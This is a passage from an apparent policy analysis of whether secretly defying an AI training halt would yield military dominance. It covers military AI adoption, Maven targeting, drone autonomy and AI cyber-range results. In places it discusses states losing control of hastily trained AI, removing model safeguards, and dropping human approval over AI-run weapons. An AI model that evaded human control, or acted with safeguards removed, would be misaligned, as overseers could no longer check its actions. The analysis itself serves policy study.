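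Pruet and colleagues describe what would follow if the fourth step did hold. If AI made one field of military science advance ten times as fast, they write, states would face "a century of military science occurring every decade". Submarines take so long to build and stay in service for so long that, at that pace, one could be obsolete before its first deployment. They present this as a hypothetical, and report that very few studies have measured AI's effect on science and that experts disagree even about whether AI speeds science up or slows it down. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, also a tenfold speedup. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think AI might slow science down, by making such good predictions from wrong theories that researchers keep those theories longer.

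Better planning might also have a large military effect, without any new weapon. Pruet and colleagues imagine traps that look attractive for several moves and turn out badly only later, for example in how an army rearranges its supplies. If the harm appears only after twelve moves, a side that can plan fourteen moves ahead can set the trap for a side that can plan only ten. A modest difference between two AIs then produces a sudden difference in results, which is an answer to the claim that an AI at level 30 couldn't dominate one at level 29. It is also a partial answer to Weisiger's point about randomising, since a commander who picks a route by tossing a coin can still lose if one of the routes is a trap. But war is much less predictable than this example, and errors build up with each move, so planning further ahead may be worth less than in a game.

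### Which doubts remain

If all five steps hold, the claim that a rival slightly behind would be safe is wrong, because the rival would fall further behind. Much of the claim that enemies would adapt is also wrong, because it holds only while both sides invent at similar speeds.

The time needed to build things is a harder problem. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories that turn out thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, but existing factories would have to build the first robots. AI might shorten this by planning production well, though it can't make concrete set faster or test a missile without launching one. If both sides in a race need two years to produce a new weapon, a six-month lead gives the leader only six months alone with it. A secret defector could have the weapon to itself for longer. But a factory for millions of drones is much harder to hide than a few thousand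 chips, and the defector's rivals might respond as soon as they saw it.

For this reason, the case for a quick decisive advantage depends heavily on cyberweapons. They don't have to be manufactured, and a state could use them early to slow its rival's AI research and gain time to build other weapons. If cyberattacks couldn't do that against a well-defended great power, the leader would have to keep its lead for years while it built an arsenal.

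The argument also assumes that the leader controls its own AI. *The three main doctrines* identifies this assumption as the main difference between people who expect dominance and those who expect extinction. A faster loop makes the assumption less safe because, as Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, each new model arrives sooner and leaves less time to check the one before. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build the next one, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's unsympathetic account of his proposal. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so such a wait could slow the loop considerably. A defector could move faster by skipping such checks, but it would be more likely to lose control of what it built.

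All five steps have to hold. If each had a 70% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones did, the whole argument would have about a 17% chance. That would make a decisive advantage unlikely, but a government might still consider a 17% chance of dominating the world, or of a rival dominating it, too large to ignore.

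## How fast armed forces can put AI to use

A government that breaks a halt to train a better model still has to get it to soldiers, sailors and analysts who can use it.

The best-known account of the delay is adoption-capacity theory, by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz explains that how quickly a military innovation spreads, and how much it changes the balance of power, depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. The money required depends on the cost of the hardware and on whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military. Organisational change is hard if the innovation disrupts what a force sees as its main task or threatens the status of the people at the top, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

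His main example is the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented in 1918. Britain was the best in the world at using battleships, so it first thought of carriers as a way to launch planes to spot targets for its battleships. The Japanese and American navies used carriers as floating airfields, which transformed naval warfare.

The two requirements also affect how long a first-mover advantage lasts. Besides the fast spread of commercial AI discussed earlier, Horowitz allowed for military uses that rivals would struggle to copy because they come out of defence research or need very costly computing power. It is harder to tell whether the need for organisational change lengthens or shortens the advantage, because it slows the leader as well as the followers. It may slow the leader more, since a force that believes it is already the best has little reason to reorganise.

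Jeffrey Ding argues that a state gains a transformative military advantage by spreading a technology widely, not merely by inventing it. He uses the term "innovation fallacy" for the belief that invention is what counts. If he is right, a halt on training would not restrict the bigger source of advantage. A state could legally spend the halt putting existing models to use across its forces, and might gain more from that than from secretly training a new one. The argument gets weaker as the gap in capability between the permitted and forbidden models grows.

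### Eight barriers

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of what slows the US military's adoption of AI. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published it in August. Steckler, a GovAI researcher and former US Army aviation officer, draws on his own service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defence companies and universities. His case study is the autonomous drone, which can navigate and make decisions without a pilot. He then asks what would happen to each barrier if the United States entered a total war with a country as strong as China.

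| Barrier | Example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that run on small onboard computers perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. | Money and talent would help, but the hardest problems might remain. |
| Cultural inertia | The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones until 2025, although units had started leaving the drones behind. | Leaders would resist at first, then give way. |
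| Bureaucracy | The Replicator programme promised thousands of drones within two years and delivered hundreds. | Purchases and reviews would speed up. |
| Politics | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drones. | Most opposition would disappear quickly. |
| Industry | One manufacturer says that building drones in the United States, without Chinese parts, costs 100 times as much. | Output would grow, but batteries, rare earths and basic chips would stay scarce. |
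| Testing | The Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew in 2013, and the Navy didn't clear it for operations until 2019. | Tests would get shorter, but systems would still have to meet a minimum standard. |
| Integration | In 2024 a warship captain fighting the Houthis in Yemen put off installing an AI update, unsure about using it in combat. | Units would still need time to retrain and reorganise. |
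| Oversight | Pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. | Approval would get faster, but commanders would still have to give it. |

The helicopter programme shows that good results are not enough to change how an army fights. When a task force in Iraq paired Apaches with drones in 2006, the mission success rate rose from 80% to as much as 95%, according to the brigade's commander. Yet the Army treated drones as an accessory for helicopter pilots rather than building new ways of fighting around the pairing. It chose the Shadow drone, which took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather that an Apache could handle. Steckler's own squadron won an award as the Army's top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the programme.

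War would remove some of the delay in putting AI to use, but perhaps too late. Western governments agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine. The first jets arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently. In Iraq, American troops urgently asked for vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, but the delays lasted years and led to hundreds of deaths. Steckler concludes that what a force has built and practised with before a war matters far more than what it can improvise during one.

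A state deciding whether to defect from a halt would usually be at peace, so it would face all eight barriers at close to full strength. Secrecy would add another, because no army can teach hundreds of thousands of officers and sergeants to rely on a system that its government denies having.

Steckler's evidence has limits. He picks his examples to illustrate each barrier and doesn't measure how much delay each barrier causes, so readers can't add up the delays to estimate how long fielding takes. He also says autonomous drones are among the hardest cases. The United States may be unusually slow, because decades of military dominance have given it little reason to hurry.

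### The "AI-first" Pentagon

The American government knows about these problems. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued an AI strategy that calls for an "AI-first" force "across all components, from front to back". It requires the military to reinvent how it operates rather than just add AI to existing work.

So far the Pentagon has mostly widened access to AI. *Every Marine AI Warrior* (2026), a blog post on the new training rules, reports that the department is giving its whole workforce of three million access to a platform called GenAI.mil, and that the Army has created a specialty for AI officers. Every Marine has to complete a 45-minute course in basic AI by the end of the year.

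Some weapons buying has also become faster. The Pentagon abolished its slow process for setting weapons requirements in 2025, before the strategy came out. That summer SpektreWorks, a company with possibly as few as fifteen employees, won a contract for a cheap attack drone copied from an Iranian design, and American forces were using it in combat within a year. But Steckler warns that some of the hurry could backfire. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered a staff cut of nearly 74% at its weapons testing office, and soldiers who don't trust a new system may not use it.

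Steckler finds that the AI systems in use mostly help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. These uses are not yet the reinvention that Hegseth called for.

### Targeting in the Iran war

One of those systems, the Maven Smart System, has spread quickly and made a large difference to the work it does. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. AI models mark possible targets, a person checks them, and the software suggests which aircraft or missile could strike each one. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Steckler, citing the White House, puts the total at over 13,000 in the first 38 days.

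The most quoted figures describe capacity. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told the journalist Katrina Manson, for her book *Project Maven*, how many targets the military could process:

| Stage | Targets per day |
|---|---|
| Before AI | fewer than 100 |
| With computer vision, which recognises objects in images | 1,000 |
| With a frontier language model (Anthropic's Claude) added | 5,000 |

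These numbers come from one person in an agency that helped run the programme, so they deserve some caution. They are also far higher than the actual rate of strikes. American forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, which is about 340 a day, or 7% of the claimed capacity. If they hit 1,000 on the first day, they averaged about 320 a day afterwards. Something other than finding targets must have limited the pace by then, perhaps the supply of aircraft and bombs, or the number of targets worth hitting. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, says that language models let America "identify and hit" 5,000 targets a day, but American forces hit far fewer than that in the war.

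Exercises in 2023 and 2024 give better evidence of what the software can do. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many people consider the most efficient in American history. That team had more than 2,000 staff, and the corps used about 20. Nobody was jamming the corps's networks or shooting at it, so the saving could be smaller in combat, but even a tenfold saving would be large.

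The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, so the platform took about nine years to reach a war on this scale. Adding the language model took much less time. Palantir, which builds the software, announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and the military was using Claude against Iran less than eighteen months later. Once a force has the data feeds, the trained users and the secure network, a new model is an upgrade to a system people already use. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. Palantir claims that the number doubles every six months, from which CSIS infers about 80,000 users a year later.

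Targeting therefore shows that armies don't always need decades to adopt new technology. A state that defected from a halt and trained a stronger model could feed it into the same platform. But changing models can be difficult. In 2026, after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said he couldn't easily turn on other models, because connecting them to classified systems takes a lot of work.

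The speed didn't win the war. Steckler writes that it was hard to get good strategic or even operational results from bombing Iran, and compares it with Vietnam, where the number of bombs dropped was a poor measure of success. This supports Weisiger's point that a state can win on the battlefield without getting what it went to war for.

But Iran is a poor guide to a war between great powers. The United States could already bomb Iran without much AI, so hitting more targets added to firepower it already had plenty of. In a war over the western Pacific, each side would try to find and sink the other's ships before losing its own, and the faster side might destroy the forces its enemy needed to strike back. A tenfold increase in targeting speed could matter far more there. Nobody has fought that war, so the Iran figures are better evidence of how fast armed forces can adopt AI than of how large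 an advantage it gives them.

### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine has strong reasons to adopt AI quickly, and it has removed many of the barriers in Steckler's table. Testing and approving an unmanned system took one or two years before 2022 and can now take two weeks. Ukraine makes hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and a soldier told Steckler that if one doesn't work, his unit stops using it.

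Yet almost all of those drones still have a human pilot. Both armies jam radio signals, and many units get around this by connecting the drone to its pilot with a long fibre-optic cable, which is simpler than making the drone fly itself. Small drones can't carry the computers and batteries that full autonomy would need. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells AI for drones, called the state of swarming "overstated".

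Where AI has caught on, it is used narrowly, to guide a drone the rest of the way if it loses contact near its target. The Fourth Law sells an onboard module that does this for $300. Steckler cites a March 2025 CSIS report that found AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%, although the strikes are still not very precise. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs about seven drones to reach one target without the module and fewer than two with it.

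That is a big gain for $300, and Ukraine got it without reorganising anything, because the pilot does the same job as before. Horowitz's theory implies that armed forces would quickly adopt a technology that is this cheap and threatens nobody's status, and that the enemy would copy it. Investigators have found the same Nvidia processors, designed to run AI on small devices, in both Russian and Ukrainian drones. Russia gets them on the grey market despite export controls.

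### China's armed forces

How much the United States loses by adopting military AI slowly depends on how fast China adopts it. The best public evidence on China's pace is *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids from companies that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024.

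The requests cover almost everything, from tools that track American ships and submarines to a system for controlling more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most have small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is testing many prototypes and drawing in commercial firms that have not worked for it before. Their essay *China's AI Arsenal* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) describes a military that is betting on incremental gains and "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" (quoted in Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure*).

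A request for a prototype is only an early step towards a weapon in use. The dataset excludes classified projects and major weapons systems, and it doesn't record which prototypes worked or reached a unit. Replicator also looked impressive as a plan, but its results fell short.

The PLA also has organisational problems. It wants AI to help commanders make decisions partly because it thinks its officers are bad at making them. That gives it a stronger motive to adopt AI than the United States has, but weak officers may also be worse at noticing when the AI is wrong. Chinese defence experts have been frank about the difficulties. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* drew on 59 of their journal articles, though these date from 2020 to 2022 and describe an earlier generation of AI. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues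 (2026), found that the PLA sees integration as the key to its plans, which is close to Ding's view.

Oversight may be changing too. The PLA's official newspaper has long promised that AI will not replace commanders, but Lim doubts that the PLA can keep that promise (*China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, 2026). An army that let AI make more decisions would remove one of the delays in Steckler's table, but it would risk acting faster on its mistakes.

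The country with the best model may not be the fastest to put AI to use. Steckler thinks China has invested in what America finds hard, such as manufacturing. If he is right, an American lead in models would translate poorly into military strength. America would then gain less from secretly breaking a halt than a simple comparison of models suggests, and China could gain more if it could get the chips.

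### Four competitions

The changes an army has to make also depend on which ways of fighting AI makes more effective. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, RAND, 2026) examines this in the competitions between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber offence and defence.

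ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives a detailed account of a report that uses Lanchester's square law, an old model of attrition, to assess the value of quantity. In this model, a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units, because each extra unit both shoots at the enemy and spreads out the enemy's fire. The article describes a battle between 300 autonomous jets and 950 cheap drones. If each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone, the jets have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

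The cost makes this new. RAND estimates that a robotic fighter could cost 4.7 times less than China's crewed J-20. If the same ratio applied to the jets in the example, the 950 drones would cost about as much as 200 jets. Autonomous aircraft also need no pilot training, and an air force could store them for years, like missiles. However, the model favors large forces because it assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy throughout the battle. Jets with longer-range missiles could prevent that.

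If RAND is right about quantity, AI would help whoever can build the most machines. China makes more than 80% of the world's commercial drones. The United States could have the better AI and still lose because it had fewer machines, unless its AI also helped it build factories.

RAND thinks AI could make military forces harder to find rather than easier, because it can plan deception as well as search for targets. It could coordinate thousands of decoys, generate fake radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. Combining reports from many sensors into one picture is also NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly once the problem gets large. This protects hidden forces less than it seems to, because many NP-hard problems have good approximate solutions and a commander needs only a picture good enough to aim with. RAND's other argument, that no amount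 of intelligence lets an AI analyse information it doesn't have, is more convincing.

They expect armies to keep the mixed system called mission command, in which senior officers set the goals and local units decide how to reach them. The reason is again a lack of information, since headquarters and the front line would still know different things even with AI at both. They think better AI could eventually favour the defender in cyber operations by writing code with fewer flaws.

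The report concludes that the advantage may go to the side that manages the transition best, regardless of who has the cleverest algorithm. Horowitz drew the same lesson from the aircraft carrier. This gives a state reason to doubt that one more training run would bring it victory. However, most of the report concerns fights in which both sides have AI, and a state that defects from a halt hopes to avoid facing an opponent that also has it.

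### When AI does the adopting

A defender of the decisive-advantage view could accept nearly all of this but argue that it concerns the wrong kind of AI. Steckler studied drones, which need factories, batteries and pilots, whereas a model that plans operations or reads intelligence needs a secure network and people willing to use it. Steckler agrees that software is easier to build and spread, and Maven is evidence of this. A cyber unit could adopt a new model even faster.

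Software has its own obstacles. Language models still make things up, and officers are wary of relying on them for decisions about life and death. In May 2026 the head of US Army special operations, Lawrence Ferguson, told a Senate committee that AI is "not a replacement for human decision-making". Running models across a whole military also takes a lot of computing power. The Pentagon has asked Congress for $4.2 billion for its own AI infrastructure, and data centres take years to build. According to a study republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), AI agents have no future in American command staffs without more computing power. But the same study found that small staffs reorganised around AI produced more workable options, and faster, than large traditional ones. Smaller staffs would also leave an army with fewer people to retrain.

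AI could also speed up its own adoption. Fitting new software to Ukraine's many kinds of drone takes hours of engineering work, which coding models can increasingly do. Maven already includes a tool that helps staff work through the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, which is a slow process. A more capable model could write training courses, run simulated tests and prepare the kind of paperwork that held up Replicator.

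How much AI shortens the time to field a new system depends on how long the steps AI doesn't speed up take. Suppose fielding takes 24 months, with 12 spent on software, planning and paperwork and 12 on building equipment and training people. If AI makes the first half ten times as fast, the total falls to about 13 months, and even a thousandfold speedup only brings it to about 12. To go lower, AI has to speed up building and training as well.

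A model only a little beyond today's probably couldn't do much about the industrial, training and cultural barriers that slow armed forces down. It might design a better battery, but people would still have to open the mine and build the plant to produce it. A model at Plan A's ceiling, better than human experts in every domain, could replace many of the people an army would otherwise have to train, for example by flying aircraft without pilots. Cultural resistance would also shrink, because there would be fewer pilots to object.

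Leaders would then have to decide how far to trust the AI. Steckler describes the rules on human approval as highly flexible and dependent on individual leaders, so a government could drop most of them quickly. A government that had just broken a halt to get ahead might be especially willing to drop them. It would then be giving control of its weapons to a new system that it had trained in a hurry and, if the project was secret, tested without its own army's help.

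## Whether defenders can keep up with AI cyberattacks

Cyberattack is the hardest case for people who expect AI to give only a small military advantage, because new cyberattack capabilities can be fielded quickly and OpenAI has already declared GPT-6 Astra Critical. Their view holds for cyberattack only if defenders adapt quickly.

### AISI's simulated networks

The best public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and measures how far a model gets in attacking them by itself. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take humans 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete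 the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16.

A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published the following month. That version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

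AISI tracks the pace of progress with a separate set of shorter tasks. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

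If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a model six months ahead of its rival could complete tasks about 2.4 times as long. This estimate is rough because only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them.

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive research. It has much stronger protections than The Last Ones, and AISI didn't plant a way in. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it.

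| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models whose scores are close. AISI's first report on GPT-5.5 recorded 2 successes in 10 attempts on The Last Ones, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Zero Energy results, however, are too lopsided to be due to chance. The table leaves out one GPT-6 Astra run that an infrastructure problem cut short. The attacks were also cheap, as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's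 *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The jump from no successes to success in every attempt in one generation weakens the argument that a rival slightly behind would be safe. However, all three models attacked the same network, and nobody had used GPT-5.6 Sol beforehand to find and repair the network's flaws, as a real rival could have done.

### Tests without a security team

The two older ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. In April, AISI said it would build harder ranges, including some with real-time incident response.

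Zero Energy has automated protection on individual computers, but no security team, human or AI, to investigate an alarm and cut off the intruder. A good team might have noticed something during a 15-hour attack. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and a configuration mistake let the models start with more access than AISI intended. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

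For these reasons Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he said Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies unaided. AISI treats its results as a minimum, since a larger budget or a human steering the model could improve them.

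The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI to evaluate Astra, tested it on real products instead of a simulated company. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) explains that Irregular's benchmark includes phones, databases and live networks, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge that Irregular had rated "Elite", and Astra didn't succeed against any fully hardened target.

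Astra found several previously unreported flaws, including one in a widely used database. Another was in a common browser, though Irregular had switched off a protection that an attacker would normally also have to defeat.

Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion tests, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. If that result holds up elsewhere, Astra is much better than Sol at breaking in but no better at staying hidden. That would matter a lot for a military operation, which may have to stay hidden for months. It would also mean that Zero Energy, which had no security team to hide from, makes Astra look more dangerous to a well-defended target than it is.

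### Defenders have the models too

When an attacker and a system's owner use similar AI to search the system for flaws, the owner's search is often easier. Irregular predicts how hard a security challenge will be partly from how much of the code the model can see, and a company that writes its own software can see all of it. The company can also test the software openly and repair the flaws it finds. An organisation that runs other people's software has less of this advantage because it has to wait for the supplier to fix flaws.

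Defenders are already using AI this way. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, an NCSC official called Chichester says the British government is finding flaws in its systems that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, recommends checking code with AI before putting it into use. Attackers can't exploit flaws that developers remove at that stage.

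Patches also reduce the stock of flaws that attackers can use. Intelligence agencies save flaws they find for later use, and an agency loses one whenever somebody else finds and fixes it. Irregular is reporting the flaws that Astra found to the companies and developers responsible. If a state had been saving the database flaw for a war, it could soon no longer use it against systems that installed the patch.

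Developers try to give defenders a head start by releasing models in stages. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival AI labs and other companies. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels of access, and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Cisco can build the models into their products, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

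In testing, the model on the upper access level answered 95% of requests for advanced security work, while the model on the lower level answered 2%, hardly more than GPT-5.6 Sol's usual 1.5%. Defenders therefore need upper-level access to look for flaws the way a skilled attacker would.

Suppose defenders get a model three months before attackers do and use that time to repair 70% of the flaws it can find. Attackers then start with the other 30%, without knowing which flaws those are. But this kind of staged release depends on the developer wanting to help defenders. A state that secretly trained a model for its own cyber command would let its attackers use it first.

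### From a break-in to a military gain

Even a successful break-in may not help much in a war. A missile can hit almost anything within range, but a cyberattack has to fit the particular software, settings and connections of its target. Taking control of an office network is also different from stopping an air defence system from firing, which requires detailed knowledge of how that system works. In Zero Energy, AISI only required the models to gain administrative control of the research computers, and they didn't have to damage anything.

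The target also keeps changing. Systems get updated, defences improve, and a secret flaw can become public from one week to the next, so Irregular's benchmark compares models only on a fixed snapshot of each system. An attacker can't freeze an enemy's network, so a state that prepares an attack in peacetime has to keep checking that the attack still works, and each check gives the enemy another chance to notice.

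An attack may also stop working after it is used, because defenders who see what happened can repair the flaw, search for it elsewhere and warn their allies. For example, the United States and Israel are widely believed to have designed the Stuxnet worm for the equipment at one Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It damaged centrifuges there, but after researchers discovered it in 2010, software companies fixed the flaws it had used, and Iran went on enriching uranium.

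Stuxnet also reached computers that had no connection to the internet, so this kind of separation, known as an air gap, is not a perfect defence. But crossing an air gap usually requires getting a person or a piece of equipment inside, and a model can't arrange that just by being better at finding flaws. Weisiger's point about unconnected computers therefore holds for attacks that have to be reliable, such as a surprise attack, where a general needs to know beforehand which enemy systems will fail.

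Weisiger also notes that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, despite long-standing fears that they would. Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine and still didn't manage it. The comparison is useful but limited, because Russia didn't have anything like Astra when it invaded. AI could remove Russia's main problem if that was a shortage of skilled people to prepare attacks, but it would help less if the problem was that defenders repaired the damage and kept going.

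AI weakens the part of this argument about attacks going stale. Staleness matters most when an attack takes years of expert work to replace. Suppose an attack relies on four flaws, each with an 80% chance of still being open when the war starts. All four will be open about 41% of the time. If the attacker has five such attacks ready, each relying on different flaws, at least one will work about 93% of the time. A model that can prepare attacks for hundreds of dollars makes it much easier to have five ready. But the extra attacks don't help if the enemy disconnects the network, and they don't give the attacker a way into other systems.

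A state might do better with espionage, which has to stay hidden but doesn't have to break anything at a chosen moment. Reading an enemy's orders or stealing its weapon designs could be worth more than cutting its power for a day.

The other important use of AI cyberattacks would be to slow a rival's AI research, which the case for a quick decisive advantage relies on. Zero Energy, with its research company, is more like that target than like a weapon system. But a real AI developer would have a security team and backups. It could rebuild its systems, perhaps after disconnecting them, so the attacker might have to repeat the attack many times to gain years rather than weeks. During a halt, the rival wouldn't be training a frontier model, so there would be little to sabotage until it found out and resumed.

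### Old equipment and secret models

The argument that defenders will adapt holds only if they install the repairs, and many do so late or not at all. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, and to take systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them effectively. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the agency says that buying "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations with longstanding weaknesses that AI can find and exploit.

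This advice is much easier for an office to follow than for a power station or a navy. An operator can't always stop a turbine to install an update, and a navy may need months to test a change to a warship's software before installing it. Some industrial equipment is so old that its manufacturer no longer writes patches. Taking such equipment offline may protect it, but may also stop people from using it properly. A patch can also help attackers for a while, because they can use it to find the flaw and more easily attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

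AI could help both sides find flaws faster and still favour attackers, because defenders also have to repair what they find. If defenders find a flaw on Monday but need 60 days to repair every copy of the system, an attacker who finds it on Tuesday has almost two months to use it. Halving the repair time would help these defenders much more than halving the time it takes to find flaws, but people and procedures often determine how long repairs take. RAND may well be right that cleaner AI-written code could eventually favour the defender, but organisations would first have to replace their existing code.

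A secret model makes this worse, because defenders don't know what to look for. Irregular's results give a rough idea of how much they might miss. Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, so at least 52 of Astra's successes, or 60%, were on challenges that the older model had failed. Defenders with only the older model might leave most of the openings the new model could find unrepaired. This probably overstates the problem, since defenders could spend longer on each system and look at its source code, but it shows that having an older model doesn't guarantee a defence against a newer one.

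During a halt, defenders could spend years repairing every flaw that a permitted model can find, leaving fewer and fewer for an attacker with the same model to exploit. A defector that had trained a stronger model could still find flaws that permitted models miss, and the value of defecting would depend on how many of those were left. Nobody knows whether important software would run out of exploitable flaws or whether each better model would keep finding more.

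The defector would also have to be careful about using what it found, because a series of attacks that no permitted model could have devised might lead other governments to suspect that somebody had broken the halt. They might blame talented human hackers instead, at least at first. But a state that wanted to keep its model secret would still have a reason to save the model for a few valuable targets, or for the start of a war.

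### The months since September

OpenAI first said in August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it couldn't rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. It strengthened the model's safeguards before release. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These safeguards hinder criminals and foreign governments that use the public version, but not a state that has the model's files and can switch the safeguards off, as was done for AISI's tests.

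The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September onwards, and ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* says the agency heard of more in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of the rise could be because organisations now recognise and report such attacks more quickly.

The most prominent attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in late November and disrupted some of its online services. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI tools appeared to have enabled it, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the government hasn't named the culprit or the tools. The article also reports that regular benefit and pension payments continued as normal, so the attack fell far short of disabling the country.

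The NCSC also found that the recent attacks exploited known weaknesses, and that the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but didn't let attackers do anything ordinary attackers couldn't do before. These findings are good evidence that slow patching is a serious problem, because defenders didn't need a better model to find the weaknesses. They do little to show that AI gives a state an advantage, since cheap attacks on known weaknesses help criminals and small states as well as great powers, and the NCSC expects openly available models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

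No government has publicly shown that a Critical-level model gave it a lasting military gain. But three months is a short time, and an intelligence agency that had used one to get into an enemy's networks would keep quiet about it. The public record is evidence against the idea that such a model brings immediate and obvious dominance, but it reveals little about espionage or attacks that a state is saving for a war.

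A state can also gain an advantage by controlling who can use AI for defence. In August, the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) warned that the American government had shown it could have powerful models withdrawn from service. If British power companies rely on an American model to find their flaws, Washington could weaken their defences just by cutting off access. A country that depends on another's model might want to train its own during a halt simply to protect itself. Doubts about how much cyberattacks achieve in war wouldn't remove that motive, but guaranteed access to the best permitted models might.

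## Whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence

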